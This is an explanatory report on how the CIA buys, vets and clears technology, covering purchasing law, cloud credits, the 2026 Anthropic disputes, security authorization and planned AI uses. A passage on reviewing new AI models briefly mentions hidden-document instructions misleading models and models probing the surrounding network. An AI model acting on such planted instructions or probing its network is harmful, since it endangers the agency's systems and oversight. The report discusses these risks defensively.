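Before the CIA relies on a company, it needs to know whether someone could use that company to spy on the agency or sabotage its work. To assess foreign ownership, control or influence, a buyer looks at who owns the company, who lends to it, who sits on its board and how much of its income comes from abroad. Another concern is supply-chain risk, the danger that an adversary could tamper with a product or cut off its supply through a component, a subcontractor or a piece of code. Even a company with only American shareholders may sell software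 built on a code library that a few volunteers maintain overseas.

The CIA has not published its vetting criteria, but some of the legal requirements are public. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires every contractor with access to classified networks or information to have a security plan that meets standards set by the Director of National Intelligence. Each contract must require the company to follow its plan, and the director must assess the plans periodically. Congress also passed a provision in 2012 titled "Enhanced Procurement Authority To Manage Supply Chain Risk", according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law.

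The Framework centralizes vetting, apparently so that one team checks each company for the whole agency. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) reported that the aim was to get new tools into use faster. A company that sells to three offices would answer the same questions only once. The central team could also notice patterns that separate offices would miss, such as one foreign investor buying small stakes in several suppliers.

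Centralization also has drawbacks. Every purchase from a new company has to go through the same team, so a staff shortage there would delay these purchases across the agency. A mistake would affect more offices, because they would all rely on the same work. The files go out of date quickly, especially for start-ups, whose ownership changes with each round of investment. A complete list of the CIA's suppliers would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

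Vetting a company is different from judging a particular use of its product. The CIA might reasonably buy office software from a company it would not trust to make equipment for a covert operation. A central team can establish the facts about a supplier, but the office making the purchase knows what would happen if the supplier failed or betrayed it. The agency has not said how the central team and the purchasing office divide the decision.

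### The CIA's purchasing law

The basic law on CIA purchasing is section 3 of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. As printed in the U.S. Code, it lets the agency use the purchasing powers in listed sections of Title 10, the law governing the armed forces, rather than creating a separate system for the CIA. Those sections cover matters such as competition between suppliers, types of contract, advance payments and the government's right to examine a contractor's records.

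Military purchasing law normally requires open competition but allows exceptions. An agency may limit competition if, for example, only one company can do the work, the need is unusually urgent, or revealing the need to many companies would harm national security. The last exception is useful to the CIA. If it publicly requested a tool to break into a particular model of phone, the phone's manufacturer and users would learn what the agency was trying to do.

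Section 3 lets the head of the agency delegate most of these powers to any CIA officer. For this purpose, the director, the deputy director and an official called the "Executive" all count as the agency's head. So Ratcliffe did not need a new law to move decisions to lower levels, and any of his predecessors could have done much the same.

Those three officials cannot delegate the determinations required by sections 3201 through 3204 of Title 10, which include the decision to buy without full competition. This limits Ratcliffe's promise to delegate "to the lowest possible level," because the officer who needs a tool cannot decide alone to skip competition and buy it from a favorite supplier. But the law allows the agency's head to decide for a whole class of purchases. Ratcliffe could, for instance, approve limited competition for a certain kind of cyber tool and leave junior officials to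 make each purchase. He has not said whether he has done so.

An official who makes one of these decisions must base it on written findings, which the CIA must keep for at least six years. The findings are final and stay inside the agency. Congress updated the section in December 2023, after Title 10 was renumbered, and the new wording appears to reserve more decisions about competition than the old wording did. The amendment was so poorly drafted that the editors of the Code had to go by what Congress probably intended.

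In its press release, the CIA also says that the Framework will help it use its "unique authorities", but doesn't name them. It probably doesn't mean section 3, because the Director of National Intelligence can use the same powers and can authorize other intelligence agencies to use them. Section 8(b) of the same act is more likely. It lets the CIA spend money without regard to the laws that govern most government spending, and account for confidential expenses with only a certificate from its director. Congress specifically left section 8(b) out when it gave the Director of National Intelligence the act's other purchasing and spending powers. The CIA probably wouldn't need this power to buy ordinary commercial software, but it might need it for a purchase that has to hide the buyer's identity.

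### Prototypes and other transactions

The legal basis for the Framework's prototype route is most likely an "other transaction", a binding agreement that is not legally a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Most federal purchasing regulations do not apply to it, so the agency and the company can negotiate their own terms, such as payment and who owns the resulting software. Federal News Network's *Intel agencies see ‘appealing’ use cases for OTAs* reports that start-ups like these agreements, while oversight bodies have warned about using them without strong controls and complete records.

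Augustine told an industry event, apparently in March 2022, that the CIA was waiting for permission to use these agreements. She liked them for the creative discussions they made possible, "not necessarily the speed". In December 2022 Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence explicit authority to make them and required the director to delegate that authority to the heads of the intelligence agencies. The agency heads must in turn delegate it, as far as practicable, to the officials who run research or put its results to use. Congress had therefore already ordered something close to what Ratcliffe announced in 2026, but only for these agreements.

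The CIA did not use its new power until the fall of 2024, nearly two years after the law passed. By April 2025 it had signed five agreements, according to GovCon Wire. Gallina said that they had taken months to award and that she wanted the next ones to go "much, much" faster. An agency can evidently be slow to use even a flexible legal power, because its staff need practice, its lawyers need to agree on terms, and someone has to be willing to try it first.

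The law has several conditions:

- An agreement may cover research or a prototype and is limited to $75 million, subject to the approval rules for large prototype projects in military purchasing law.
- Before ordering the finished product in quantity under a follow-on contract, the agency must consult the people who will use it and survey comparable products on the market.
- If the product is software, the agency must have a way to make it work with other companies' software, including by promoting open programming interfaces, which let one program exchange data with another.
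- The supplier of that software must also provide the newest commercial version that meets security requirements.

The conditions on follow-on contracts address a common weakness of prototypes. A product that works in a small team's demonstration, with clean data and the developers in the room, may still fail when a thousand officers start using it. A successful prototype may also have no place in the next year's budget. To address this, the law reproduced by CounselStack set up a trial program that lets the Director of National Intelligence choose up to ten projects a year, from the CIA and five other intelligence bodies, for special attention in the budget. The program ends on December 31, 2027.

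Fragogiannis knows this kind of purchasing well. ExecutiveGov reported that she was previously director of contracts at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and The Cipher Brief's article suggests that the CIA wants to adopt DARPA's flexible methods. DARPA's job is mostly done once it has shown that a technology works, and other organizations then put it into service. But the CIA has to run what it buys, sometimes for many years, so it cannot copy DARPA's approach to the later stages.

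### Which rules bind the agency

| Rule | Can the public read it? | Does it bind the CIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 of the CIA Act of 1949 | Yes | Yes, when the agency uses the military purchasing powers listed there |
| Section 8(b) of the same act | Yes | It mainly frees the agency from rules that apply to other spending |
| The 2022 law on other transactions | Yes | Yes, for every such agreement |
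| Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rulebook | Yes | The head of the digital directorate spoke in 2025 of complying with it; most of it does not cover other transactions |
| The intelligence agencies' joint policy on other transactions | The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send it to Congress, not to publish it | Yes |
| The Acquisition Framework | Only in summary | Yes, as an internal instruction that the CIA can change |

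A company that loses a competition can read the statutes and the general rulebook, but it cannot check whether the CIA followed the Framework. It would also have trouble relying on a promise in a press release. The six-month target, for example, is a goal the CIA set for itself, and the agency has not said that a company gets anything if the agency misses the target.

### Signing

Once the agency has chosen a supplier, a contracting officer signs for the government. The Framework should mainly reduce the number of people who have to agree before that. The officials closest to a problem know best whether a product works, but they are also the most eager to have it and may not know what other offices pay for it. Delegation can also make fraud easier if the controls are weak.

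The new procurement chief is supposed to coordinate the purchasing system. In 2021 Augustine said the post's duties were carrying out purchases, making policy and training staff. She also said her office had set up a strategic framework for acquisitions and wanted to buy "at the speed of mission", a phrase Ratcliffe also used in 2026. So at least one earlier effort had aims similar to those of the 2026 reform, and the CIA has not explained what happened to it.

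Some delays are outside the agency's control. Griffith said the NSA has trouble buying software subscriptions at the start of the government's financial year on October 1. Congress has often not passed a full budget by then, and a temporary one may cover only a few weeks of a subscription that the supplier sells by the year. The NSA now schedules such purchases for January, when it is more likely to have its full budget. The CIA also depends on money from Congress, so if its reviews get faster, it may sometimes just wait longer for funds after a contract is ready.

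### Amazon's credits and the cost of leaving

Ending a contract is harder than signing one, particularly in cloud computing, and the credits that AWS offered at the June summit, worth up to $1 billion, could make ending one even harder. Amazon summarized the terms as "migrate qualified workloads to AWS, receive credits," where a workload is a program together with the data and computing power it uses. Amazon said the credits would remove the migration costs that had kept some systems "locked in" to the agencies' own data centers.

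The credits do not need a new contract. According to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026), AWS will provide them through Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), the intelligence agencies' existing cloud program. AWS modeled the offer on its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA (2025) announced up to $1 billion in savings for federal agencies under that agreement through the end of 2028.

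Divided equally among the 18 intelligence agencies, the maximum would give each only about $56 million in credits through October 2030. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reported that agencies earn the credits by reaching migration milestones rather than by signing contracts. This protects AWS from paying for migrations that never happen. It also means that an agency gets the full benefit only after it has migrated, which is the hardest step to undo.

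An example with invented numbers shows how the credits affect later choices. Suppose that moving a system to AWS costs $5 million and credits cover all of it. Some years later, the agency pays AWS $4 million a year to run the system, and a competitor offers to do it for 10% less, which would save $400,000 a year. If the second move also costs $5 million and nobody offers credits, the agency would need more than twelve years to recover the cost, so AWS could raise its price somewhat and still keep the agency as a customer.

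Much of the cost of leaving comes from small technical decisions. Programmers use the database and security tools that their cloud company provides, and another company's versions work differently. To switch, the agency would have to rewrite software, retrain staff and obtain a new security authorization. The credits can still be worth taking, because old data centers are expensive and an agency that cannot afford to leave its own is already trapped. But the credits pay only for moving into the company's cloud, not for leaving it later.

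The CIA has some protection because AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM all won places on C2E in 2020, so the agency can ask them to compete for new work. The credits weaken that protection a little because a competitor now has to beat AWS's discounted price. Before accepting the credits, the CIA could ask for a limit on prices after 2030 and estimate the cost of moving each system again. The data sprint might also help if it puts the agency's data into forms that any cloud can use.

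It is unclear how far the CIA has committed itself. Channel Dive, citing AWS, reported that Ratcliffe confirmed in his remarks that the agency would use the credits. His prepared text does not mention them, though he may have done so on stage.

### The Anthropic disputes

Two events in 2026 involving the AI company Anthropic showed the government the risks of depending on a supplier. In the first, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the move in court.

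The designation shows that "supply-chain risk" can mean more than foreign tampering. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the government had previously reserved the label for American adversaries. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that he also called officials' threats contradictory. They had threatened both to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards, and the second threat implied that its models were essential to national security. Hegseth let classified networks keep using the technology for another six months without explaining why a risky supplier could stay that long. For the CIA's central vetting team, this means a supplier can suddenly become unacceptable for reasons that no check of its owners or code would have revealed.

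The order covered every agency, including the CIA. The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services said within days that they had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). The CIA has not said publicly whether it had used them or had to give them up. It could well have had access, since Nextgov/FCW reported that Anthropic first gained a foothold in defense and intelligence through its partnership with AWS, the CIA's longtime cloud supplier.

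In the second dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Ratcliffe gave his speech on June 30, while the models were still unavailable, and the prepared text does not mention them. There is no public evidence that the withdrawal disrupted the CIA's work. If the agency had obeyed the February order, it may already have had little access to Anthropic's models by June.

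CIA officials say they want several suppliers. One told Fortune in May 2024 that the agency was "not tying our boat" to particular language models or vendors and was evaluating nearly all the leading ones. In April 2026, after the first dispute, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. Defense One noted that he did not name Anthropic. The policy therefore predates the dispute, though the dispute gave the agency a better reason for it.

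Ellis's phrase covers only part of the risk, because the government can also cut off a supplier. A company's restrictions set off the first dispute, but the government chose to respond with a ban, and the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal in June. A second supplier helps in either case, unless the government acts against both at once.

A second supplier also helps little if nobody has prepared to switch to it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pursuing several language models. But the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in the March article that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products the military was using in operations in Iran. To have a usable backup, the CIA would need a second model that already runs on its classified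 networks and that officers have tried on real tasks. The agency would have to pay for that model even in years when it hardly used it. It should also check where the two models run, because two AI companies that both depend on AWS could become unavailable together.

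## Clearing a system to run on classified networks

After the CIA signs a contract, an official still has to grant the software an authority to operate. Ratcliffe said that before he arrived, the required security assessment added at least nine months to a purchase. In February 2026 the CIA promised a faster process without describing it, but the rules any such process must satisfy are public.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards, turned that duty into a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires intelligence agencies to follow such a framework. Its directive of October 25, 2024, *Intelligence Community Information Environment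 Risk Management*, sets out who makes each decision.

### The seven steps

Suppose the CIA has bought a program that searches and summarizes reports from its human sources. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) divides the work into seven steps, which would go roughly like this:

1. Prepare: the agency names the people responsible and decides how much risk it can tolerate.
2. Categorize: staff work out how much harm would follow if someone read the data, altered it or made it unavailable. Under ODNI's directive, the potential impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A leak of these reports could get a source killed, so the impact here is high.
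3. Select: staff choose safeguards, which NIST calls controls. For this program they might include encryption, limits on who can open each report and a log of every search.
4. Implement: engineers build the controls in and document how they work. Some controls are office procedures, such as a rule for removing an officer's access when she changes jobs.
5. Assess: a tester checks that the controls are in place and do what they are supposed to do.
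6. Authorize: a senior official weighs the remaining risk against the value of the program and decides whether to accept it.
7. Monitor: staff keep checking the program for as long as it runs, because both the software and the threats change.

The third step is a large one because NIST's catalog has more than 1,000 controls, several hundred of which apply to most military and intelligence systems, according to *Outpaced*, a study of software approval from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026). NIST expects agencies to adapt the list to their needs. Some military officials accept a small set of critical controls at first, while others want every control finished before they approve anything.

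The authorizing official makes the decision at the sixth step. This official must be a government employee, normally the agency's chief information officer, and cannot also be the tester. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or reject it.

An authorizing official may also appoint delegates to speed up approvals, but they can approve only systems whose failure would have a low or moderate impact. This is another limit on Ratcliffe's promise to push decisions down to the lowest possible level. A delegate may be able to approve a program for booking meeting rooms, but the authorizing official must approve one that searches source reports.

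Agencies neglect monitoring more often than any other step. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll found that agencies rarely achieve it and that officials tend instead to approve a system for one to three years and review it again when the approval expires. Approval also doesn't guarantee security. ODNI's directive probably covered the open-source system that hackers breached in November 2026, because the directive applies to unclassified systems that intelligence agencies run mainly with intelligence money.

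### Where the months go

Few reliable figures exist on how long authorization takes. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no official benchmarks for the whole process or any single step. The people involved also measure from different starting points. A program manager may count from the day the contract is signed, while an authorizing official counts from the day a complete set of documents arrives.

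The available figures are rough and mostly military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* reports that in April 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, was planning to use AI tools to shorten the authorization process, which took months or years. Carroll reports that at least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. She also cites a cybersecurity company's internal survey of 20 federal projects, in which authorization took up to 36 months.

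These figures may overstate the CIA's problem. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, and a newcomer can spend months finding the right one. Carroll thinks intelligence agencies can move faster because they have flatter organizations, a single process and shared computing services that everyone has to use.

Even so, some of the same delays affect the CIA. A company may not know what the agency expects until late in the process, because the instructions and forms may be on networks that outsiders can't access. If it discovers a requirement after building the product, it has to change the design. More than half of the 20 projects in the survey lost time waiting for passwords or access to websites.

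Repeated testing lengthens the clearance process. Under ODNI's directive, an official must approve each system separately on each "security fabric", meaning the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, and in each environment where it runs. A product that the CIA wants on all three networks therefore needs three approvals, and a second agency that wants it may have to repeat the process. Much of the work is reading compliance records. *AI in Action*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes "cybersecurity déjà vu", in which staff go through the same records for one system after another because the systems share a component.

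The separation of the networks also slows software updates and repairs. Because a Top Secret network is isolated from the internet, someone has to bring each new version in through a controlled transfer, scan it for malicious code, install it and check that it works without the outside services it may have relied on. The developers often work on an unclassified copy of the system, which has no real data and needs its own approval. They can't easily study a fault that appears only on the classified version unless they have the clearance to see it.

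Assessors need the right clearance and an understanding of the software, the likely attackers, the mission and the paperwork. Few people understand all four, and fewer also have the clearance. Carroll gives the example of assessors who demand documents about physical hardware for a system that runs in a cloud. Faster background checks could help a little, but newly cleared people would still need to know how to test an AI model. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency described using AI for small decisions that then go to a human.

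After the assessment, the documents go to the authorizing official, who in the military may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. The official also has good reason to be slow, because they will have to answer for a break-in to a system they approved, but rarely for a useful tool that arrived late. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical fixes had sat awaiting approval, and believed that software was the reason civilians had died. The study does not identify the incident, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

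Suppliers cause some of the delay. Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) argue that the delay is rarely one party's fault and that many vendors and program managers are unprepared for the government's requirements. As the Marine Corps' former authorizing official, Ray Letteer might be expected to defend the people who do that job, but Carroll also found that companies often submit incomplete documents. Sometimes the companies have been careless, and sometimes nobody told them what the documents should contain.

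### Accepting another agency's tests

The most obvious way to save time is for one agency to accept another's security assessment instead of repeating the work, a practice called reciprocity. ODNI's directive requires intelligence agencies to do this as far as practical, without further testing unless their own authorizing official thinks it's necessary. The accepting agency should still test anything it has set up differently.

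The exception gives a cautious official wide discretion. If two agencies disagree, the intelligence community's chief information officer mediates and can make recommendations to the agency's head, but the directive does not let that officer impose a decision. The directive is stricter about the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When a partner approves one of its own systems to hold American intelligence at an equivalent classification, American agencies must accept that approval.

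Officials also cannot accept earlier tests they don't know about. Carroll found that military programs often cannot search one another's records, so they start again from scratch. ODNI has tried to solve this problem for the intelligence agencies. *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), its press release of March 26, announced a shared repository of cybersecurity authorizations for all of them, as well as new policies to promote reciprocity with the Pentagon. Reciprocity matters because a military system that handles raw intelligence may need approval from both sides.

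ODNI credits the repository with "ending duplicative hardware and software assessment and authorization efforts". That claim is probably too strong, since the directive still lets an official order new tests. The press release does not show how many authorizations the repository contains, how often agencies reuse them or how much time they have saved. A good measure of the repository's value would be the number of assessments that agencies skipped because it already contained one for the same product.

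Under reciprocity, a flaw that the first agency missed can end up in every agency that relied on its test. A sound test may also not apply elsewhere, because a product that is safe for 50 analysts with the same clearance may be unsafe for 5,000 people who are each allowed to see different files. The repository needs strong protection because its assessments list unfixed weaknesses.

A common format would make the records easier to reuse. On June 30, 2026, NIST issued a revised guide to security plans that emphasizes machine-readable data. Carroll wants the military and intelligence agencies to adopt one such format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, so staff no longer have to copy evidence from one agency's forms to another's.

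### Continuous authorization and ready-made platforms

A traditional approval covers a system as it was on the day of the test. "But software is dynamic, it changes," Arrington said, as quoted by Carroll. Continuous authorization instead approves the way a team builds and tests its software, so the team can release updates that pass the agreed tests without seeking a new decision each time. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, received this kind of approval in 2018, and the Pentagon published criteria for all its organizations in 2024.

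The method helps mostly after the first approval. A company new to the government still has to build the automatic tests, arrange the monitoring and win an official's confidence. Carroll notes that nearly all claims of approval "in a day" or in 90 days come from programs that had already done this. The development system also becomes a tempting target. An attacker who takes control of it can send harmful code to users as an approved update, and the automatic tests will stop the code only if they are designed to detect it.

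An agency can also run new programs on a platform it has already approved. The platform supplies shared safeguards such as firewalls, login checks and activity logs. According to Carroll, these can satisfy more than 80% of the controls required for a program designed to run on it, leaving the developers to handle the rest. This is probably the most useful remedy for a small company, which would struggle to build its own secure classified network.

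But a weakness in the platform endangers every program that runs on it, and a program written for one platform is expensive to move. Amazon's cloud credits could make that problem worse. The platform can also become outdated. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long approvals can keep the company from bringing to its classified clouds the more secure designs it already offers elsewhere. ODNI said in March that sharing classified commercial data centers with the Pentagon had cut costs in half, but sharing them may also mean that one failure affects both.

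Congress has pressed the Pentagon to speed up authorizations. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal. Carroll points out that these requirements do not apply to the officials who approve systems for the intelligence agencies. A supplier whose approval at the CIA takes too long has no comparable right to an explanation.

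### When a new AI model arrives before the review ends

The delay is a bigger problem for AI models because they change quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google had released four models in seven weeks. If that pace continued, Google would release more than 20 models during a nine-month review. Some would be cheaper or smaller versions rather than replacements, but the agency could easily approve a model that its maker had already replaced.

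The CIA could review every version of a model, review the platform once and let models change freely, or review only changes above a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, the agency receives one new model a month and a full review takes nine months. Under the threshold system, every model gets a standard two-week test, and one in six differs enough to need a full review.

| Approach | Full reviews under way at a time | Wait for a new model | Main danger |
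|---|---|---|---|
| Review every version | 9 | Nine months | Officers work with old models, and assessors are overloaded |
| Review the platform once | None after the first | Only the time needed to transfer and install it | Nobody checks how the new model behaves |
| Review changes above a threshold | 1 or 2 | Two weeks for most, over nine months for the rest | A dangerous change falls below the threshold |

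To review every version, the agency would need enough qualified people for nine reviews at once. Without them, the reviews would become superficial or the backlog would grow. Carroll expects AI to widen the existing skills gap. Assessors used to ordinary software may ask for documents that make no sense for a model or that nobody can produce.

A review of the platform covers much of the risk. On an isolated network, no version of a model can send secrets back to the company that made it, and the platform can control which files the model may use for each officer. But models differ in how easily an attacker can mislead them with instructions hidden in a document, which matters more if the model can send messages or change files. The mistakes that officers encounter in daily use may also change with each version.

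The threshold approach depends on a good definition of a large change. Military programs have to document "significant" changes and may have to resubmit them, but Carroll found that the rules do not define the word precisely. A program manager who wants to release an update has an incentive to call it small. For AI, the agency could require a full review whenever a model gets access to new data or permission to take new actions. That rule would still miss a model that has the same permissions but is much better at finding flaws in the network around it, so the standard test should measure such skills too.

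For most office uses, an approved platform and a short test of each model looks like the best compromise. A long review is easier to justify if the model can act on its own or access the names of sources, even if officers have to use an older model in the meantime. ODNI's directive seems to allow this approach, because an official can attach conditions to an approval and the directive does not specify when a new component requires a new decision.

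The tests are still developing. In August 2025 NIST asked for comments on a concept paper about sets of controls for AI systems. Carroll proposes that AI agents continually attack approved systems to look for weaknesses, because there are too few skilled human testers. She acknowledges that the agents can be wrong and that people may trust them too much. The agents' results would be most useful if assessors regularly planted known flaws to see how many the agents found.

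### The NSA outage and the cost of haste

Changing software on a classified network can cause an outage, as happened at the National Security Agency (NSA). On November 17, 2026, the network that NSA employees use to exchange classified information began to fail. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important capabilities were still working.

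Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, gave a more specific explanation. He traced the outage to repairs for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). An alert the month before had led to urgent calls to install the repairs, and some systems did "not come back up" afterward. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources. The two official accounts could both be true, since the NSA may have installed urgent repairs during maintenance it had already scheduled.

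The NSA closed its Maryland headquarters to most employees that evening. The next day it staggered their arrival because logging in put the most strain on the network, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The disruption lasted three days. Two people familiar with the situation said intelligence work at the agency's Georgia site did not suffer, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Still, many employees lost working time, and the same failure during a crisis could have done more damage.

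AI is likely to make this kind of choice more frequent. The Associated Press reported that AI helped find the flaws in PHP, though Matishak wrote during the outage that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw responsible. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI directs federal agencies to find weaknesses and coordinate repairs, according to *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026). As agencies find more flaws, they will have more repairs to install, and each repair can break something.

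Waiting to install a patch is dangerous too, because attackers can study the published patch to learn what flaw it fixes. Managers of an isolated network have somewhat more time, since outsiders can't reach it directly over the internet. Isolation protects less against someone already inside, as the theft of the CIA's hacking tools showed.

An agency can reduce both risks by testing a patch on a copy of the system, installing it on a few machines first, and keeping the old version ready to restore. In August 2025, NIST revised its catalog of controls to make software patches more secure and reliable. An authorizing official could require these precautions as a condition of the original approval, and staff could then install an urgent patch without waiting for a new decision.

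## Putting AI into officers' work

A model that has passed its security review will still give poor answers if it cannot find the agency's records. Ratcliffe wants the "data sprint" to make those records easier to find and combine. He did not say which collections the project covers or when it will end.

### Finding and combining the data

The agency has tried something similar before. The CIA wrote in 2024 that it had re-engineered how it managed intelligence data in 2019 so that any officer with a valid need could find it. By April 2025, the agency's Office of Artificial Intelligence had also built a searchable repository of tools and datasets and a central platform for running AI models. The office's director, Lakshmi Raman, described both at a conference covered in Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). The need for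 an "aggressive" sprint a year later suggests that these efforts left much undone, although it may also reflect new data arriving in new forms.

Suppose an officer wants everything the agency has on one arms dealer. One office has recorded his name in Arabic script, another has used a Latin spelling, and a third has only his passport number. Some records are scans that no search program can read. A language model can handle different spellings, but it usually writes its answer from only a few dozen passages that a search program has picked out of the archive. If the search misses the most important report, the answer may read well and give no hint that anything is missing.

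Standardization helps by giving each person, place and organization one identifying number and recording dates, sources and classification levels the same way everywhere. It can also introduce mistakes. If someone gives two men with the same name a single number, every later search will mix up their records.

Other gaps are deliberate, and standardizing the data won't and shouldn't close them. The CIA keeps its most sensitive files in compartments that only approved officers may open, usually to protect a source or a collection method. A search program should show an officer only the files that officer is allowed to see, so two analysts can ask the same question, get different answers and not know why.

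Combining collections is both useful and dangerous, as an invented example shows. The agency has a list of 200 engineers in a foreign missile program, a set of 50,000 hotel bookings, and the dates and cities of 300 meetings between CIA officers and their sources, without the sources' names. It matches the engineers to the bookings and finds 12 who travel abroad, where an officer could approach them. It then adds the meetings and finds that one of the 12 always travels to a city where a CIA officer is meeting a source. He is probably already a CIA source, so no one should approach him by mistake.

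A foreign intelligence service that stole only the list of meetings would learn something about the CIA's habits, but with all three collections it could identify the spy.

Merging collections can also let more people cause such a leak. If ten collections have 100 readers each and nobody can read more than one, a dishonest reader can steal only one collection, but if the agency merges all ten and drops the old limits, any of the 1,000 readers can steal everything. The Vault 7 theft was so damaging partly because the cyber center had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another.

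The agency can get much of the benefit by leaving the collections where they are and searching across them with each officer's permissions. It should also log the searches and avoid training a shared model on restricted files, because the model could later repeat their contents to someone not allowed to see them. Even then, an officer with legitimate access to many collections could piece together a secret that none of them contains alone.

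Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) go further in *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. They want intelligence agencies to unify their datasets, which they think would reduce duplication and give a more complete picture. Their plan includes cybersecurity, but they do not discuss how unifying the data would make a leak more damaging. Rachel Grunspan is a former director of the CIA's Digital Futures team, and all three give their own views rather than the agency's. The journal described her co-authors as working in the Directorate of Digital Innovation, a small sign that the directorate still had its old name in December 2025.

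### What the CIA uses AI for

CIA officials have described several uses of AI in public, nearly always in general terms:

- Sorting foreign media. The CIA's open-source office was already doing this by October 2024. Raman also mentioned open-source collection at an AWS summit in Washington, MeriTalk reported.
- Triage, which means deciding what officers should look at first. The CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI*, apparently from 2024, describes using AI to sort a mixture of public and secretly collected material.
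- Translation and transcription. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) listed both among the CIA's uses in October 2024. Translation is an old use. The agency already had AI for it before Linda Weissgold retired as head of analysis in 2023, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune (2024).
- Answering questions from public and commercial data. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies were using a CIA tool similar to ChatGPT, Fortune reported.
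- Work on classified networks. The Washington Times (2025) reported in April 2025 that the CIA had put generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, on its top secret systems.
- Drafting and checking analysis. Deputy Director Michael Ellis described this in April 2026, mostly as a plan.

Ellis gave the most detail in a speech on April 9, 2026, at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico's story, which the blog Simple News Channel (2026) reposted, reports that the CIA "tested" 300 projects, including some for processing large datasets and translating languages. The CIA may have kept only a few of the projects it tested, and neither article reports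 how many of them officers now use in their daily work.

Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The accounts differ on how much people had to do with it:

| Account | How it describes the report |
|---|---|
| Government Executive | The agency used AI to generate it |
| Politico, via Simple News Channel | "Autonomous" |
| The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico | "Fully autonomous" |
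| Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) | Written "without human involvement" |
| SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's summary | "AI-assisted" |

Calling a report AI-assisted is very different from claiming it was written without human involvement. In an AI-assisted report, an analyst might have chosen the question, picked the sources and rewritten half the text. A report written without human involvement would be a much bigger step, though somebody must still have set up the system and decided what to do with the result. None of the accounts includes Ellis's exact words on this point, the report's subject, or whether an officer checked it or a policymaker read it. Until the CIA describes how it made the report, careful readers should conclude little more than that it was "AI-generated."

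Ellis expected the agency to build drafting tools, which he called AI "coworkers", into all its analytic platforms within the next couple of years. They would draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, test conclusions and compare drafts with the agency's standards for good analysis. They would also point out trends for analysts to investigate. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

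Ellis also said the CIA had doubled its technology-related intelligence reporting, by which he meant reports about foreign countries' technology, such as Chinese semiconductors. The increase does not show that AI had made analysts more productive.

Raman has described the move from separate AI projects to everyday use as a change of strategy. In April 2025 her strategy had three parts: studying AI as an intelligence subject, using it to help the agency's work, and governing it. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*, which was probably published later, reports that she added a fourth, to put AI directly into work such as analysis, intelligence collection and covert action. She wanted AI to be "available all the time" so officers could build it into their daily routines.

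### Ratcliffe's case for speed

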